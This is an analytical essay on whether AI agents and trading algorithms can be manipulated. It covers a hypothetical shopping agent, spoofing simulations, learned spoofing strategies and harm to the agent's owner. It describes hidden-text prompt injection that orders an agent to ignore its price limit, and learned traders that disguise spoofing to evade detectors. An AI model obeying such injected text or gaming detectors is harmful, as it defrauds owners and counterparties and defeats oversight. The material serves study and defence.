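People also have a motive for accepting this objection too quickly. *The corrupting influence of AI as a boss or Counterparty* proposes that people excuse unethical behaviour towards an AI counterparty on the grounds that it isn't human. The excuse might still be correct, but someone who has just sold a faulty laptop to a program, for example, isn't impartial about it.

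### No reasoning to bypass

Under many definitions, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or depreciating the target's capacity to reason. Gabriel and colleagues say that, at least in standard cases, it bypasses a person's rational capabilities. A critic can object that a program running a fixed calculation has no such capacities, and no autonomy to undermine either, since it pursues whatever goal its owner gave it.

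Ana's agent is autonomous in the sense that it buys things without asking her, but not in the sense that matters to most moral philosophers, because it can't reconsider whether it wants a laptop at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists think manipulation is harmful in itself because people who are manipulated are not in control of their own behaviour. A program that never had that kind of control can't lose it. This is a good reason to think that tricking the agent doesn't wrong it as tricking Ana would wrong her, but it doesn't show that the trick works differently on the agent than on Ana.

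The argument requires only a process that can weigh evidence well or badly, and Ana's agent has one. The selected test result led the agent to 90%, when the right answer was 61% given how the seller was choosing what to send. This can fairly be described as "depreciating" the agent's capacity to reason, even though its calculation ran normally.

Some definitions don't require reasoning at all. Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition of manipulation alongside their definition of deception, and it too requires no intent. A human registers something from a language agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and one of the following explains the response:

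- the agent's influence bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
- the human acquired a faulty mental state;
- the human was under pressure, facing a cost for not doing what the agent said.

If the target can be another agent, Ana's agent meets the condition about faulty states whether or not it deliberates. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also covers jokes and plot twists, so meeting it is fairly weak evidence of manipulation on its own.

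The objection is stronger against simpler programs. A program that buys any laptop whose seller has more than four stars hardly evaluates its options. Someone who fakes the rating gives the program a false input, but the program has no process of judgement to corrupt.

### Covertness without awareness

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. If Ana's agent is never aware of anything, every influence on it is equally hidden, including an honest test report, so covertness doesn't distinguish manipulation from other influences.

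One reply is to drop the requirement that manipulation be covert. Gabriel and colleagues treat covertness as a common feature of manipulation, not a necessary one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives the example of guilt trips, which can work on people who recognise them. This answers the objection, but it removes one way of distinguishing manipulation from ordinary persuasion, where the target generally knows what the other party is trying to do.

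*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists three components of manipulation: an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to change it, and plausible deniability. The covertness lies in the manipulator's deniability, which doesn't depend on what the target is aware of. The seller could plausibly deny having misled anyone, because the laptop did pass a test. But a shopping agent doesn't accuse anyone, so the seller would be denying it to Ana or to a court. On this account, covertness depends partly on people other than the agent, which seems odd if the agent is supposed to be the target.

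A more promising definition counts an influence as covert if the target lacks information about it that would have changed the target's choice. Hiding the nine failed tests clearly meets this definition. If the runs are independent, one pass in ten is about 43 million times as likely from a faulty laptop as from a sound one, and Ana's agent would have declined if it had seen all ten results. The open and hidden versions of the seller's report therefore affect the agent differently, whether or not it is aware of anything. Carroll and colleagues worried that a person who is unaware of an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it. It isn't obvious what consent would mean for Ana's agent, but the agent did fail to resist the influence.

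This definition alone is too broad to identify manipulation. A seller who does not reveal the lowest price she would accept also withholds information that would change the buyer's choice, but that is normal bargaining. The manipulator must also exploit how the target forms its beliefs. Some programs are also too simple for the definition to apply. A program with room for only one test result could not have used the other nine, so the objection is largely right for that program.

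### The owner as the real target

Perhaps the seller manipulated Ana and the agent was only the instrument, just as someone who paints a spot on a telescope's lens deceives the astronomer rather than the telescope.

But the astronomer uses the telescope to form a belief about what is there. Ana formed no belief about the laptop, because her agent bought it before she saw anything. The telescope comparison would fit if the agent had summarised the evidence and asked her to approve the purchase, because the seller would then have misled Ana as well.

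*Owner-Harm* (2026), a paper on threats from AI agents to the people who deploy them, formally separates the agent from the owner. It describes an agent as

𝒜 = ⟨*M*, 𝒯, ℰ, π⟩,

where *M* is a language model, 𝒯 the tools it can use, ℰ the possible states of its environment and π its policy. The owner deploys the agent, gives it access to resources and answers for what it does. The owner also has a separate utility function, which measures how good each state of the environment is for the owner. Harm to the owner is direct if the agent is its proximate cause. It is indirect if an adversary manipulates π so that the agent takes the harmful actions.

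On this model, the adversary acts on the agent and the owner suffers the loss. The definitions assume that someone can manipulate a policy, so they can't prove it, but they do show that one party can be manipulated and another harmed without any contradiction. This also happens when a fraudster persuades a company's bookkeeper to pay a false invoice. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) also lists AI systems, along with individuals and groups, among the targets of people who use agents to cause harm, though it covers a wider range of abuse than manipulation.

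### Misleading a system or overwriting it

A programmer might say that Ana's agent simply had a bug. It treated a selected test result as if nobody had selected it, and the seller took advantage.

Some tricks on software are only exploits, meaning interference that makes a system malfunction or overwrites its instructions. If the seller had used a stolen password to change the agent's rule to "buy at any price", no belief about the laptop would explain the purchase, so the trick would not be manipulation in the sense used here.

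But using an agent's flaw isn't always an exploit. People have flaws too, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation between people partly as exploiting vulnerabilities in how they make judgements. The distinction depends on whether a belief about the relevant facts explains the agent's choice. An observer can test this by giving the agent correct information about those facts, from a source it trusts, before it acts. Ana's agent declines if it learns of the nine failures, so the seller had misled it. If an agent's rule is "buy at any price", it still buys, which shows that the seller had overwritten it.

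Impersonation usually counts as misleading. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes attackers who pose as a trusted user, agent or component so that a vehicle's software accepts their instructions or information. The resulting driving plans still follow normal safety rules, so a later check would find nothing wrong with them. The software is working normally but misidentifies the sender. If it identified the sender correctly, it should stop complying.

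It is harder to say whether adversarial images count as manipulation. These images contain small changes, often too small for a person to notice, designed to make an image-recognition program give a wrong answer. Suppose the seller's photograph shows a cracked screen, but altered pixels cause the part of Ana's agent that reads images to report that the screen is intact. That part has malfunctioned, because the altered pixels are not evidence of an intact screen. The agent as a whole, however, has formed a false belief from a source it normally relies on, and a repair shop's note about the crack would correct it. It seems best to say that the seller misled the agent by using an exploit on one part of it. A critic could object that the image reader is part of the agent just as eyes are part of a person, and that giving someone a drug that blurs their vision is not manipulation. But using the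 blurred vision to get them to sign something they misread probably is manipulation.

Credit scores raise a different problem, because people can change them without giving any false information. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) notes that over 90% of US lenders use the FICO algorithm to judge whether people are likely to repay, and that information about what it measures is public. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that this raises her score has probably become more reliable, so her higher score isn't misleading. Another borrower might pay off a credit card just before the bank reports the balance and borrow the money again the next day. This could raise her score without making her any more likely to repay.

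Carroll and colleagues call this behaviour strategic manipulation, or gaming, and distinguish it from manipulation in their own sense because it involves users taking advantage of how a system behaves. That distinction identifies who is influencing whom, but it doesn't settle whether the system was misled. A simple scoring formula probably wasn't, because it applied fixed weights to accurate figures and may have no belief about the borrower beyond those figures. But a lender, human or artificial, can be misled by the score if they take it as evidence of whether she will repay.

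Some cases described as manipulating an algorithm involve no false belief. Silk (2022), in *The Ethics of AI Behavior Manipulation*, describes police in California who played loud Disney songs while investigating a stolen vehicle. They reasoned that YouTube would flag the copyrighted music and remove any footage of them. A filter that did so would identify the music correctly, and correct information would not change its decision. The police were using a rule for a purpose it wasn't meant for. The same article, published by the Prindle Institute, cites Andrew Burt's warning that making an algorithm more transparent makes it easier to manipulate. In this everyday sense, people can manipulate an algorithm much as they manipulate a lever, so common usage gives the argument little support.

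Text hidden in a web page can either mislead a language-model agent or overwrite its instructions. For example, a laptop listing could falsely claim, in white text on a white background, that the laptop passed every test. If the agent believes the claim, the seller has misled it, just as a visible lie would. The hidden text could instead be a command to buy immediately and ignore the price limit. If the agent obeys because it thinks the command came from its user, it has a false belief about the sender, and a label saying "text written by the seller" should stop it from obeying. If it obeys despite the label, the command has overwritten its instructions. The same sentence could mislead one model and overwrite another's instructions, so the wording alone doesn't show which has happened. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a borderline case in which an outsider covertly steered an agent through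 a document that the agent used for guidance and the outsider could edit.

### Putting a clerk in the agent's place

Another test is to imagine a human clerk doing the agent's job, with the same documents and rules, and ask whether the same act would manipulate the clerk. If a seller sent a clerk one clean test report and concealed nine failures, most people would say the seller had manipulated the clerk. Most would say the same of someone who pretended to be the clerk's employer. A clerk who enforced YouTube's copyright rule would remove the police footage even if she knew why the music was playing, so the police would not have manipulated her.

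The test is less useful when people and software have different weaknesses. A clerk would see the cracked screen in the altered photograph. She wouldn't see white text on a white background, and if someone pointed it out, she would probably dismiss the seller's order to ignore her price limit. These methods could still manipulate an agent, just as stories about plane crashes can manipulate a nervous passenger even if they have no effect on a pilot. The test is therefore better evidence when it indicates manipulation than when it doesn't.

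The comparison also has to be fair. Changing an agent's code is closer to interfering directly with a clerk's brain than to forging her rulebook, because a clerk can wonder whether her rulebook is genuine. It also matters how much the clerk knows. An experienced buyer might ask how many times the seller ran the test, but almost anything that fools the agent would also fool a clerk who knew no more than the agent does.

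A sceptic can accept every result about the clerk and reply that she counts as manipulated because she has a mind. The test can't rule this out, because it depends on the assumption that the clerk and the agent are alike in the ways that matter. The test is more useful for identifying what kind of act the seller performed. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk similarly distinguishes the influencer's manipulative behaviour from the target's manipulated behaviour, and argues that each needs its own account.

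### Which accounts admit algorithms

Klenk holds that a target's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. In *Othello*, Iago's lies violate Othello's entitlement to the truth and lead him to kill Desdemona. If a bad dream had convinced Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful, Klenk says, the killing would have been tragic but not manipulated. Othello could complain of Iago's manipulation even if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, because the fault lies in how he came to believe it. It also doesn't matter whether Iago is a man or a cyborg, so a machine can be the manipulator.

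On this account, it is much harder for a machine to be the target. If nobody can wrong Ana's agent, it has no entitlement to the truth that the seller could violate. However, Klenk's formula requires only that some injustice explain the behaviour. The seller wronged Ana, and that wrong helps explain why her agent bought the laptop, so the formula, read literally, could count the agent's purchase as manipulated. That reading probably stretches an account that Klenk wrote to explain how technology manipulates people.

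The other accounts give mixed answers about the hidden test failures. Several of them come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey.

| Account | Did the seller manipulate Ana's agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trickery | Yes | The seller caused a faulty belief. |
| Misusing the target's capacity to act on reasons | Yes, if weighing evidence counts as responding to reasons | The agent weighed the evidence and reached the wrong answer. |
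| Hidden influence | Yes, if covertness means missing information | The agent lacked results that would have changed its choice. |
| Literally bypassing reason | No | The agent's calculation ran normally. |
| Pressure | No | The agent could decline at no cost. |
| Indifference to giving reasons | Probably | The seller chose the report because it would work, but the account assumes a target that has reasons. |
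| Injustice | No, unless a wrong done to Ana is enough | Nobody wronged the agent itself. |

The literal bypassing account excludes the agent that the seller misled but might include the agent whose rule the seller changed with a stolen password, even though the second case looks much less like manipulation. That is a reason to doubt the account, which already fits few cases of manipulation between people.

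Under the pressure account, some language-model agents might count as agents that can be manipulated, if repeated demands can eventually make them comply. A narrow agent concedes only when the terms of the deal change, and changing the terms is bargaining or coercion rather than manipulation.

Someone who thinks no algorithm can be manipulated could argue that belief requires consciousness, or that only beings who can be wronged can be manipulated. Neither position depends on how well an agent weighs evidence, so on either view an agent could become a far better judge of laptops without becoming something a seller could manipulate.

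## How one trading algorithm misleads another

The laptop sale is hypothetical, but researchers have simulated in detail how one program could play a similar trick on another in financial markets. In spoofing, a trader places orders it intends to cancel, to make others misread supply or demand. Prosecutors have charged people with spoofing trading programs.

### Reading the order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, which *From informal markets to Limit Order Book dynamics* (2025) describes as the most common arrangement in markets where everyone can see the orders. A limit order specifies a price and a quantity. An order to buy is called a bid and an order to sell is called an ask, and each stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no set price and trades immediately with the best offers available.

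Waiting orders give some information about where the price is heading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined five Nasdaq stocks on one day in 2012. When bids exceeded asks near the best prices, a small price rise tended to follow, most clearly for Intel and Microsoft. A program that reads the order book can therefore do better than one that ignores it, provided the orders reflect what traders really want.

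### Spoofing step by step

Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated traders that read the book using a rule called heuristic belief learning. Before bidding, such a trader estimates the chance that a seller will accept a bid at price *P*:

*f*(*P*) = (TBL + AL) / (TBL + AL + RBG).

TBL is the number of recent bids at *P* or less that led to a trade, and AL is the number of recent asks at *P* or less. These bids and asks are evidence that a bid of *P* would be enough to get a trade. RBG is the number of rejected bids at *P* or more, which are evidence that a bid of *P* would be too low. If the trader values a share at *v*, it bids the price that maximises (*v* − *P*) × *f*(*P*), its gain from a trade times the chance of getting one.

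Suppose that a belief-learning buyer values a share at $103 and finds this book:

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|
| $102 | | 3 |
| $101 | | 1 |
| $100 | 1 | |
| $98 | 2 | |

Earlier, when prices were lower, six bids at $99 and one at $100 led to trades. Since then, four bids at $100 have failed, counting the one still waiting. The only recent asks are those in the book. The buyer therefore estimates the chance of success at 6/10 for a bid of $99, 7/11 for $100 and 8/8 for $101, where it can accept the waiting offer. It does best by bidding $99, with an expected gain of 0.6 × $4 = $2.40.

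The share on offer at $101 belongs to a spoofer, which now does the following:

1. It bids for 20 shares at $99, just behind the best bid of $100. Anyone selling at the market price will trade with the $100 bid first, so the spoofer is unlikely to have to buy anything.
2. The 20 bids find no seller, and after a while the buyer counts them as rejected. RBG at $99 rises from 4 to 24.
3. The buyer recalculates its best price and accepts the offer at $101.
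4. The spoofer, having sold its share, cancels the 20 bids.

| Buyer's price | Estimated chance before | Expected gain before | Estimated chance after | Expected gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 60% | $2.40 | 20% | $0.80 |
| $100 | 64% | $1.91 | 64% | $1.91 |
| $101 | 100% | $2.00 | 100% | $2.00 |

The spoofer sold for $101 instead of the $100 it could have got by accepting the best bid. The buyer gave up a 60% chance of paying $99 because it believed that the chance had fallen to 20%. That belief was false. The spoofer would have withdrawn its 20 bids before anyone could accept them, so they were no evidence that sellers had become harder to find at $99. If the buyer had learned this in time, it would have gone back to bidding $99, so the spoofer misled it by the test that separates misleading an agent from overwriting its instructions.

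Spoof bids can push prices up by misleading sellers as well as buyers. Sellers use a reversed version of the formula, which counts bids at *P* or more as evidence that someone will pay *P*. A seller that has 20 bids at $99 in its memory may therefore keep asking for that price even after the genuine bids have dropped below it.

### The Wang and Wellman model

Wang and Wellman's market had 28 or 65 ordinary traders and, in some runs, one spoofer. They traded a single security whose underlying value drifted at random around 100,000. Each ordinary trader arrived at random times, received a noisy observation of that value and placed an order for one unit. Some used heuristic belief learning. Others used "zero intelligence" strategies, which ignore the pattern of orders in the book and set a price by adding or subtracting a random profit margin from the trader's own estimate of the value. The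 spoofer kept a bid for 200 units one price step below the best bid. The book otherwise held an average of 12 or 30 orders on each side.

To isolate the spoofer's effect, the researchers ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting. Both runs in a pair had the same traders, arrival times and values, but only one had a spoofer. Prices rose after the spoofer arrived in every setting that included belief learners. The price gap between paired runs tended to widen when most traders were belief learners, because each one's higher bids reinforced the others' mistake. Zero-intelligence traders partly corrected that mistake in settings where they were the majority. The effect stopped growing or shrank towards the end of a run, when the belief learners had more observations of their own to rely on.

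*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper with the same main title, reports that belief learners in the smaller market together lost an average of 184 units of surplus (trading profit plus the value of what they held at the end), while zero-intelligence traders gained 19. In the larger market, belief learners lost 238 and zero-intelligence traders gained 40. The most that all traders together could have gained was about 18,400 in the smaller market and 43,500 in the larger one, so the net loss was under 1% of that maximum in both.

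The spoofer's gain from spoofing was also modest. A trader that bought one unit cheaply and sold it later made an average of 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without it in the smaller market, and 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without it in the larger one. These simulations are better evidence that spoofing works on this type of trader than that it is very profitable.

The researchers also let the ordinary traders choose among eleven strategies, and looked for equilibria in which none would gain by switching. Without a spoofer, at least some traders chose belief learning in most settings. With a spoofer, fewer did, but some still chose it in most settings. Even then, markets with belief learners generally produced larger total gains than markets without them. A trader can therefore do better by keeping a method that a spoofer is known to exploit than by ignoring the order book.

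A spoofer exploits the same beliefs that make a trader better at its job. Zero-intelligence traders have beliefs too, since they update an estimate of the security's value whenever they receive a new observation, but they are immune to spoofing because spoof orders don't affect that estimate. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) notes that its own version isn't strictly zero intelligence, because it also checks the current best prices. A manipulator can exploit a belief only if it can influence the evidence for that belief.

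A trading algorithm can sometimes ignore the data a spoofer corrupts and still keep most of the useful information. Wang and colleagues had belief learners ignore the second-best price on each side of the order book, close to where the spoofer usually placed its orders. Without spoofing, these traders did about as well as before, because most of the useful information was in the best bid and ask. When a spoofer was present, it barely moved prices. The spoofer could place its orders further back in the book, but orders there had less effect even on traders that read the whole book.

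### Programs that learned to manipulate

Wang and Wellman wrote their spoofer's strategy by hand. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had already modelled spoofing with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A trading program might therefore learn to spoof even if its owner wanted only profit.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested this in a simulated stock market with about a thousand traders, ten of which predicted short-term price moves from the order book. A learning trader was rewarded for its trading profit, less a small fee for each message to the exchange. It saw only a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether selling them now would meet its profit target. It could buy immediately, sell, wait, place a bid slightly below the market price, or cancel or refresh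 that bid.

A restricted version that could only buy immediately, sell or wait made about $400 a day. The full version averaged between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of the bids, mostly at the expense of traders that read the order book. A detector trained to recognise spoofing gave the full version's behaviour an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. Byrd's hand-written spoofing policy scored 0.842, and an honest policy scored 0.

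Byrd did not tell the program to spoof or reward it for spoofing as such, but chose the actions available to it and had already checked that they could be combined into a profitable spoofing strategy. The experiment shows that a profit-maximising learner will find spoofing when its available actions allow it. It is weaker evidence about how often ordinary trading systems would do so. In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) use a mathematical model to derive a more general result, and they say this result applies to any learning algorithm. In the model, individually harmless actions become manipulation when they occur in a particular order, and they conclude that conditions on Nasdaq favour learning such sequences.

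Learned strategies can also be more damaging than simple ones. Gu (2024) tested a learned spoofing strategy and a carefully tuned one against belief-learning and zero-intelligence traders. Both were highly profitable and harmed the market more than Wang and colleagues' original spoofer did.

Some of what economists call market manipulation does not involve misleading another agent. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied a trader with outside contracts whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from transactions in the market. The trader, some of whose strategies came from deep reinforcement learning, accepted lower profits in the market in order to move the benchmark and gain more on its contracts. Parties with the opposite contracts would lose. All the other traders in the market used zero-intelligence strategies, so they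 drew no beliefs from the order book that the manipulator could distort.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), a learning algorithm traded in a market where a formula determined how its own trades moved the price. It found profitable manipulation when volatility was moderate but not when it was high. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) reports that a network with only 162 adjustable parameters learned to repeatedly buy up an asset, push up its price and later sell, so discovering manipulation evidently doesn't take a sophisticated program. But a formula has no beliefs, so profiting from one isn't enough to show that one agent manipulated another.

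### A trader that posts on social media

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learning trader another means of influence, social-media posts. About every 30 seconds, the trader chose one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another for how positive or negative a post should be. The experiment turned the second number into words such as "extremely negative", and a small language model wrote a post expressing that view. These posts went into a simulated feed alongside others that a language model had generated from real order data.

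The target was a second trading program that read a sample of the feed about once a minute. It labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence score between 0 and 1, then added up the scores for each label and traded on the label with the highest total. If it had sampled three negative posts with scores of 0.6 each, it would have sold. If the sample had also included two strongly positive posts with scores of 0.95 each, the positive total would have been 1.9 against 1.8 for negative, and it would have bought.

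The learning trader increased its profit by controlling the tone of its posts. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, puts the increase at about 50%. The tactic resembles a "pump and dump" scheme, in which someone talks up an asset before selling it. Byrd built the target to be open to manipulation, so its vulnerability is an assumption of the experiment, not a finding.

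The language model wrote the misleading text by following an instruction about tone, and did not choose to mislead anyone. The program that selected the tone had learned which numbers led to profit but did not understand the posts. If anything in this system was a manipulator, it was the two programs together.

### Does the manipulator need an intention?

US law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel an order. Byrd points out that the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading, so a program that discovers the practice by chance may not violate the rule. Many philosophical definitions of manipulation also require an intention to influence the target.

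Hal Ashton proposed conditions for intention that an observer could apply to a program, in *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms*. Roughly, an algorithm directly intends a result if:

- it could have acted otherwise;
- it can observe or infer the result;
- it can foresee that its action may cause the result;
- it aims at the result.

Byrd's spoofing program meets all four conditions with respect to profit. It had other actions available, observed its earnings, estimated how much each action would earn and chose accordingly. It may also meet them for a higher selling price, since its inputs included whether selling would meet its profit target. It does not meet them for misleading other traders, because nothing in the program represents other traders and it therefore could not foresee that they would form false beliefs.

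Ashton also defines ulterior intent, doing one thing with the intention of doing another later. This is closer to the legal idea of placing a bid in order to cancel it. When Byrd's program valued a new bid, its estimate included the expected rewards from later actions, including cancelling. Someone who read its policy could therefore often predict the cancellation when it placed the bid. Researchers could test for this intent by removing only the program's ability to cancel and checking whether it still placed the bids. Byrd's restricted version could neither place nor cancel these bids, so comparing the two versions doesn't answer this question.

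Klenk instead drops intention from the definition of manipulation. In *Manipulative Machines*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson also argue that a machine can manipulate without intending to. Any such definition needs another way to distinguish spoofing from ordinary trading, because traders routinely cancel orders. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, and that the median order lasts less than a second. A trader that withdraws a bid after bad news may leave others with a false impression of demand, but few people would call that manipulation.

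The difference could lie in why the orders pay. A spoofer's bids earn money because others misread them, and they would earn nothing in a market where nobody reacted to them. The trader that withdrew its bid after bad news placed it in order to buy, and gained nothing from the false impression. Nandi and colleagues compute a quantity that could help to test this. They run the same strategy twice on the same simulated market path, once with prices that respond to the orders on display and once with prices that don't:

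*D* = *V*(responsive) − *V*(unresponsive),

where *V* is the trader's final wealth. If *D* is positive, the strategy benefits from the price response. They stress that this is not a legal test, and a strategy with a positive *D* can still lose money overall.

A positive *D* also doesn't prove that anyone formed a false belief. In a separate simulation where prices moved only through the reactions of other traders, Nandi and colleagues found that a trader's displayed orders near the best price moved the market. But much of the effect may have come from those orders absorbing trades rather than from other programs reading the order book. Wang and Wellman's spoof orders never traded, so this explanation doesn't apply to their results.

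The intention-free approach seems better for judging whether a target has been manipulated. The buyer in the $101 example made the same mistake for the same reason whether the spoofer's strategy came from a person's plan or from trial and error. Intention matters more for deciding whether to blame the person who built or deployed the spoofer.

### Detecting and preventing spoofing

One defence is to hide part of the order book. Wang and colleagues tested a market that hid the best one, two or four prices on each side. Hiding one or two made spoofing less common in most settings and increased traders' total gains where the underlying value was moderately stable. In volatile markets, hiding even a little information cost the belief learners more than it saved them. A spoofer could look for the hidden prices with small test orders, but this usually wasn't worth the effort and risk.

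Spoofing looks easier to detect in simulation than it may be in real markets. Byrd's detector used only whether each of a trader's last 20 actions was an order or a cancellation, and whether it involved buying or selling. In about 520,000 test sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. But all the examples of spoofing came from variants of one hand-written strategy, and public market data don't show which orders come from the same trader. Manipulators can also adapt. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a program that learned both to spoof and to make its orders look like legitimate market making, which means continually offering to buy and sell.

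Byrd then used the detector to train the learning trader. One method reduced the reward for a profitable sale in proportion to the detector's score, so that a sale scored at 0.8 earned 20% of its normal reward. Another made actions with high scores less likely. The trader's average score fell from 0.755 to 0.072 with the first method and 0.043 with the second, and it still made about $20,000 a day. Byrd concludes that it remained profitable without learning to spoof. But the traders that read the order book lost about $85,000 a day on average, compared with under $2,000 when the learner could not place or cancel passive bids. The learner may have found an honest strategy that hurt them, or a form of spoofing that the detector missed, as Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the detector can detect.

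Nandi and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as traders. In 1,680 simulated sessions of 12 minutes each, the models either bought a set number of units or acted as market makers. None of their orders triggered the spoofing rules. Every alert was for a self-match, where a trader's new order trades with its own earlier one. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing schedule that would escape detection, it refused in all 240 rounds. These results are consistent with Byrd's, because his program learned only from the profits of thousands of earlier trades, while the language models had legitimate tasks and no such training.

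Nandi and colleagues also tested gates, which are checks that reject an order before it reaches the market. Gates eliminated the self-matches but cut the amount that Sonnet both bought and sold as a market maker by about 15%. Most of the rejections happened because Sonnet tried to quote at more price levels than the gate allowed, not because of self-matching.

A gate can also make a detector look better than it is. In one set-up, the gate limited a trader's waiting orders on each side to twice the normal quantity at the best price, but one of the spoofing rules raised an alert only at three times the normal quantity, so that alert could never go off while the gate was on. Automated searches also found order schedules that benefited from moving the price without triggering any of the rules. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 test sessions that used those schedules, but it also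 flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions.

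## Who is harmed when an agent is manipulated

In the spoofing example, the program that paid $101 for a share was spending the money of whoever it was trading for, just as the $480 in the laptop sale belonged to Ana. An agent in a transaction acts for its owner, so harm done through the agent is harm to the owner. On this owner-representative view, tricking an agent can harm somebody even if the agent has no feelings or welfare of its own, because its owner does.

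People can accept this view about who bears the loss without agreeing on whether the seller manipulated the agent. Someone who thinks the seller merely took advantage of a badly built program will usually still agree that Ana lost money.

### How much Ana lost

Counterfactual harm is the amount by which someone is worse off than she would have been without the act in question. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formula for it. When it is clear both what happened and what would have happened otherwise, their definitions reduce to

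harm = max{0, *U*(without the act) − *U*(with the act)}

benefit = max{0, *U*(with the act) − *U*(without the act)},

where *U* measures how good the result is for the person affected, and "max{0, …}" replaces any negative number with zero. If it is uncertain what would have happened otherwise, they average over the possibilities.

Because of the misleading evidence, Ana pays $480 for a laptop worth either $200 or $600 to her. Her agent would otherwise have declined, and she would have gained nothing.

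| | Faulty laptop | Sound laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's result with the manipulation | −$280 | +$120 |
| Ana's result without it | $0 | $0 |
| Harm | $280 | $0 |
| Benefit | $0 | $120 |

The laptop has a 50% chance of being in either condition, so the expected harm is $140 and the expected benefit is $60. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the change in expected utility, which here is a loss of $80.

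The $80 figure matters most when the laptop is sound, because Ana is then $120 better off and the outcome alone shows no harm. The seller's agent still steered her into a bet she would have refused at the original odds, and she won only by luck. If a seller did the same to 1,000 buyers, about 500 would gain $120 each and 500 would lose $280 each, for a combined loss of $80,000.

The expected loss depends on which probability one uses. The original 50% is right if the seller could have produced the evidence whatever the laptop's condition, for instance by repeating the stress test until the laptop passed. If the seller stops after ten runs, as in the earlier calculation, a pass raises the chance that the laptop is sound to 61% and the expected loss falls to about $38. A seller who has watched nine runs fail knows that the laptop is almost certainly faulty, and given that information the expected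 loss is almost the full $280. Only the agent's own estimate of 90% clearly shouldn't count, because the manipulation produced it. That estimate makes the purchase look like an expected gain of $80.

Richens and colleagues keep harm and benefit separate because the same average can hide different risks. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, but the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of all patients. A seller who overcharged Ana by $80 would cost her as much on average as the faulty-laptop gamble, but the expected harm would be $80 rather than $140. An owner who particularly dislikes being made worse off could reasonably penalize the gamble more heavily.

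### Worse off than what?

The calculation assumes that there would have been no sale without the manipulation. But if an honest seller's agent would have lowered the price to $380 instead, and Ana's agent would have bought at its original 50% estimate, then the manipulation cost her $100, whether or not the laptop was sound. Richens and colleagues deal with this by comparing an action with a chosen default, such as a placebo in a drug trial or standard care in a negligence case.

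*Owner-Harm* uses a simpler comparison, defining harm to the owner as a fall in the owner's utility from before the agent's actions to after them. This definition misses the harm in the case of the spoofed buyer, who valued the share at $103 and paid $101. The trade left the buyer's owner $2 better off, but without the spoofer the program would have bid $99, with an expected gain of $2.40 by its own estimate. The spoofer therefore cost the owner about 40 cents. The definition also misses lost bargains. If a rival seller falsely persuaded Ana's agent that a sound $480 laptop was faulty, Ana would have the same money as before but would have missed a gain of $120.

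*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead compares the outcome with a default level of utility. In the simplest case, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and a different action would have left her better off. Whether the spoofed buyer's owner was harmed would then depend on whether the default is what he had before the trade or what an honest market would have given him. Richens and colleagues object that this definition can classify harmless actions as harmful. For transactions, it seems better to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the trick, although people may disagree about what that was.

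### Attributing the agent's acts to Ana

Ana never saw the listing, so anyone who holds the owner-representative view needs to explain why she owes the $480. The law of agency, which covers people such as brokers and purchasing managers who act for someone else (the principal), provides a model. As Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*, when an agent discloses the principal and has authority to make a deal, the contract is between the principal and the third party, and "the agent vanishes". The principal may also have to honour a deal that the agent had no authority to make, if the principal gave the agent a job title or documents that suggested otherwise. These rules protect third parties, who would be reluctant to deal with agents if principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones.

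The same rules fit software imperfectly. A human agent agrees to the relationship and can pay for mistakes. Someone who spends $150 on overnight delivery despite a $100 limit may owe the principal the extra $50. Ana's agent has no money, so she bears the cost of its mistakes unless a bank reverses the payment or the agent's provider accepts the loss. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) therefore argues against applying agency law directly to programs and instead uses it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent.

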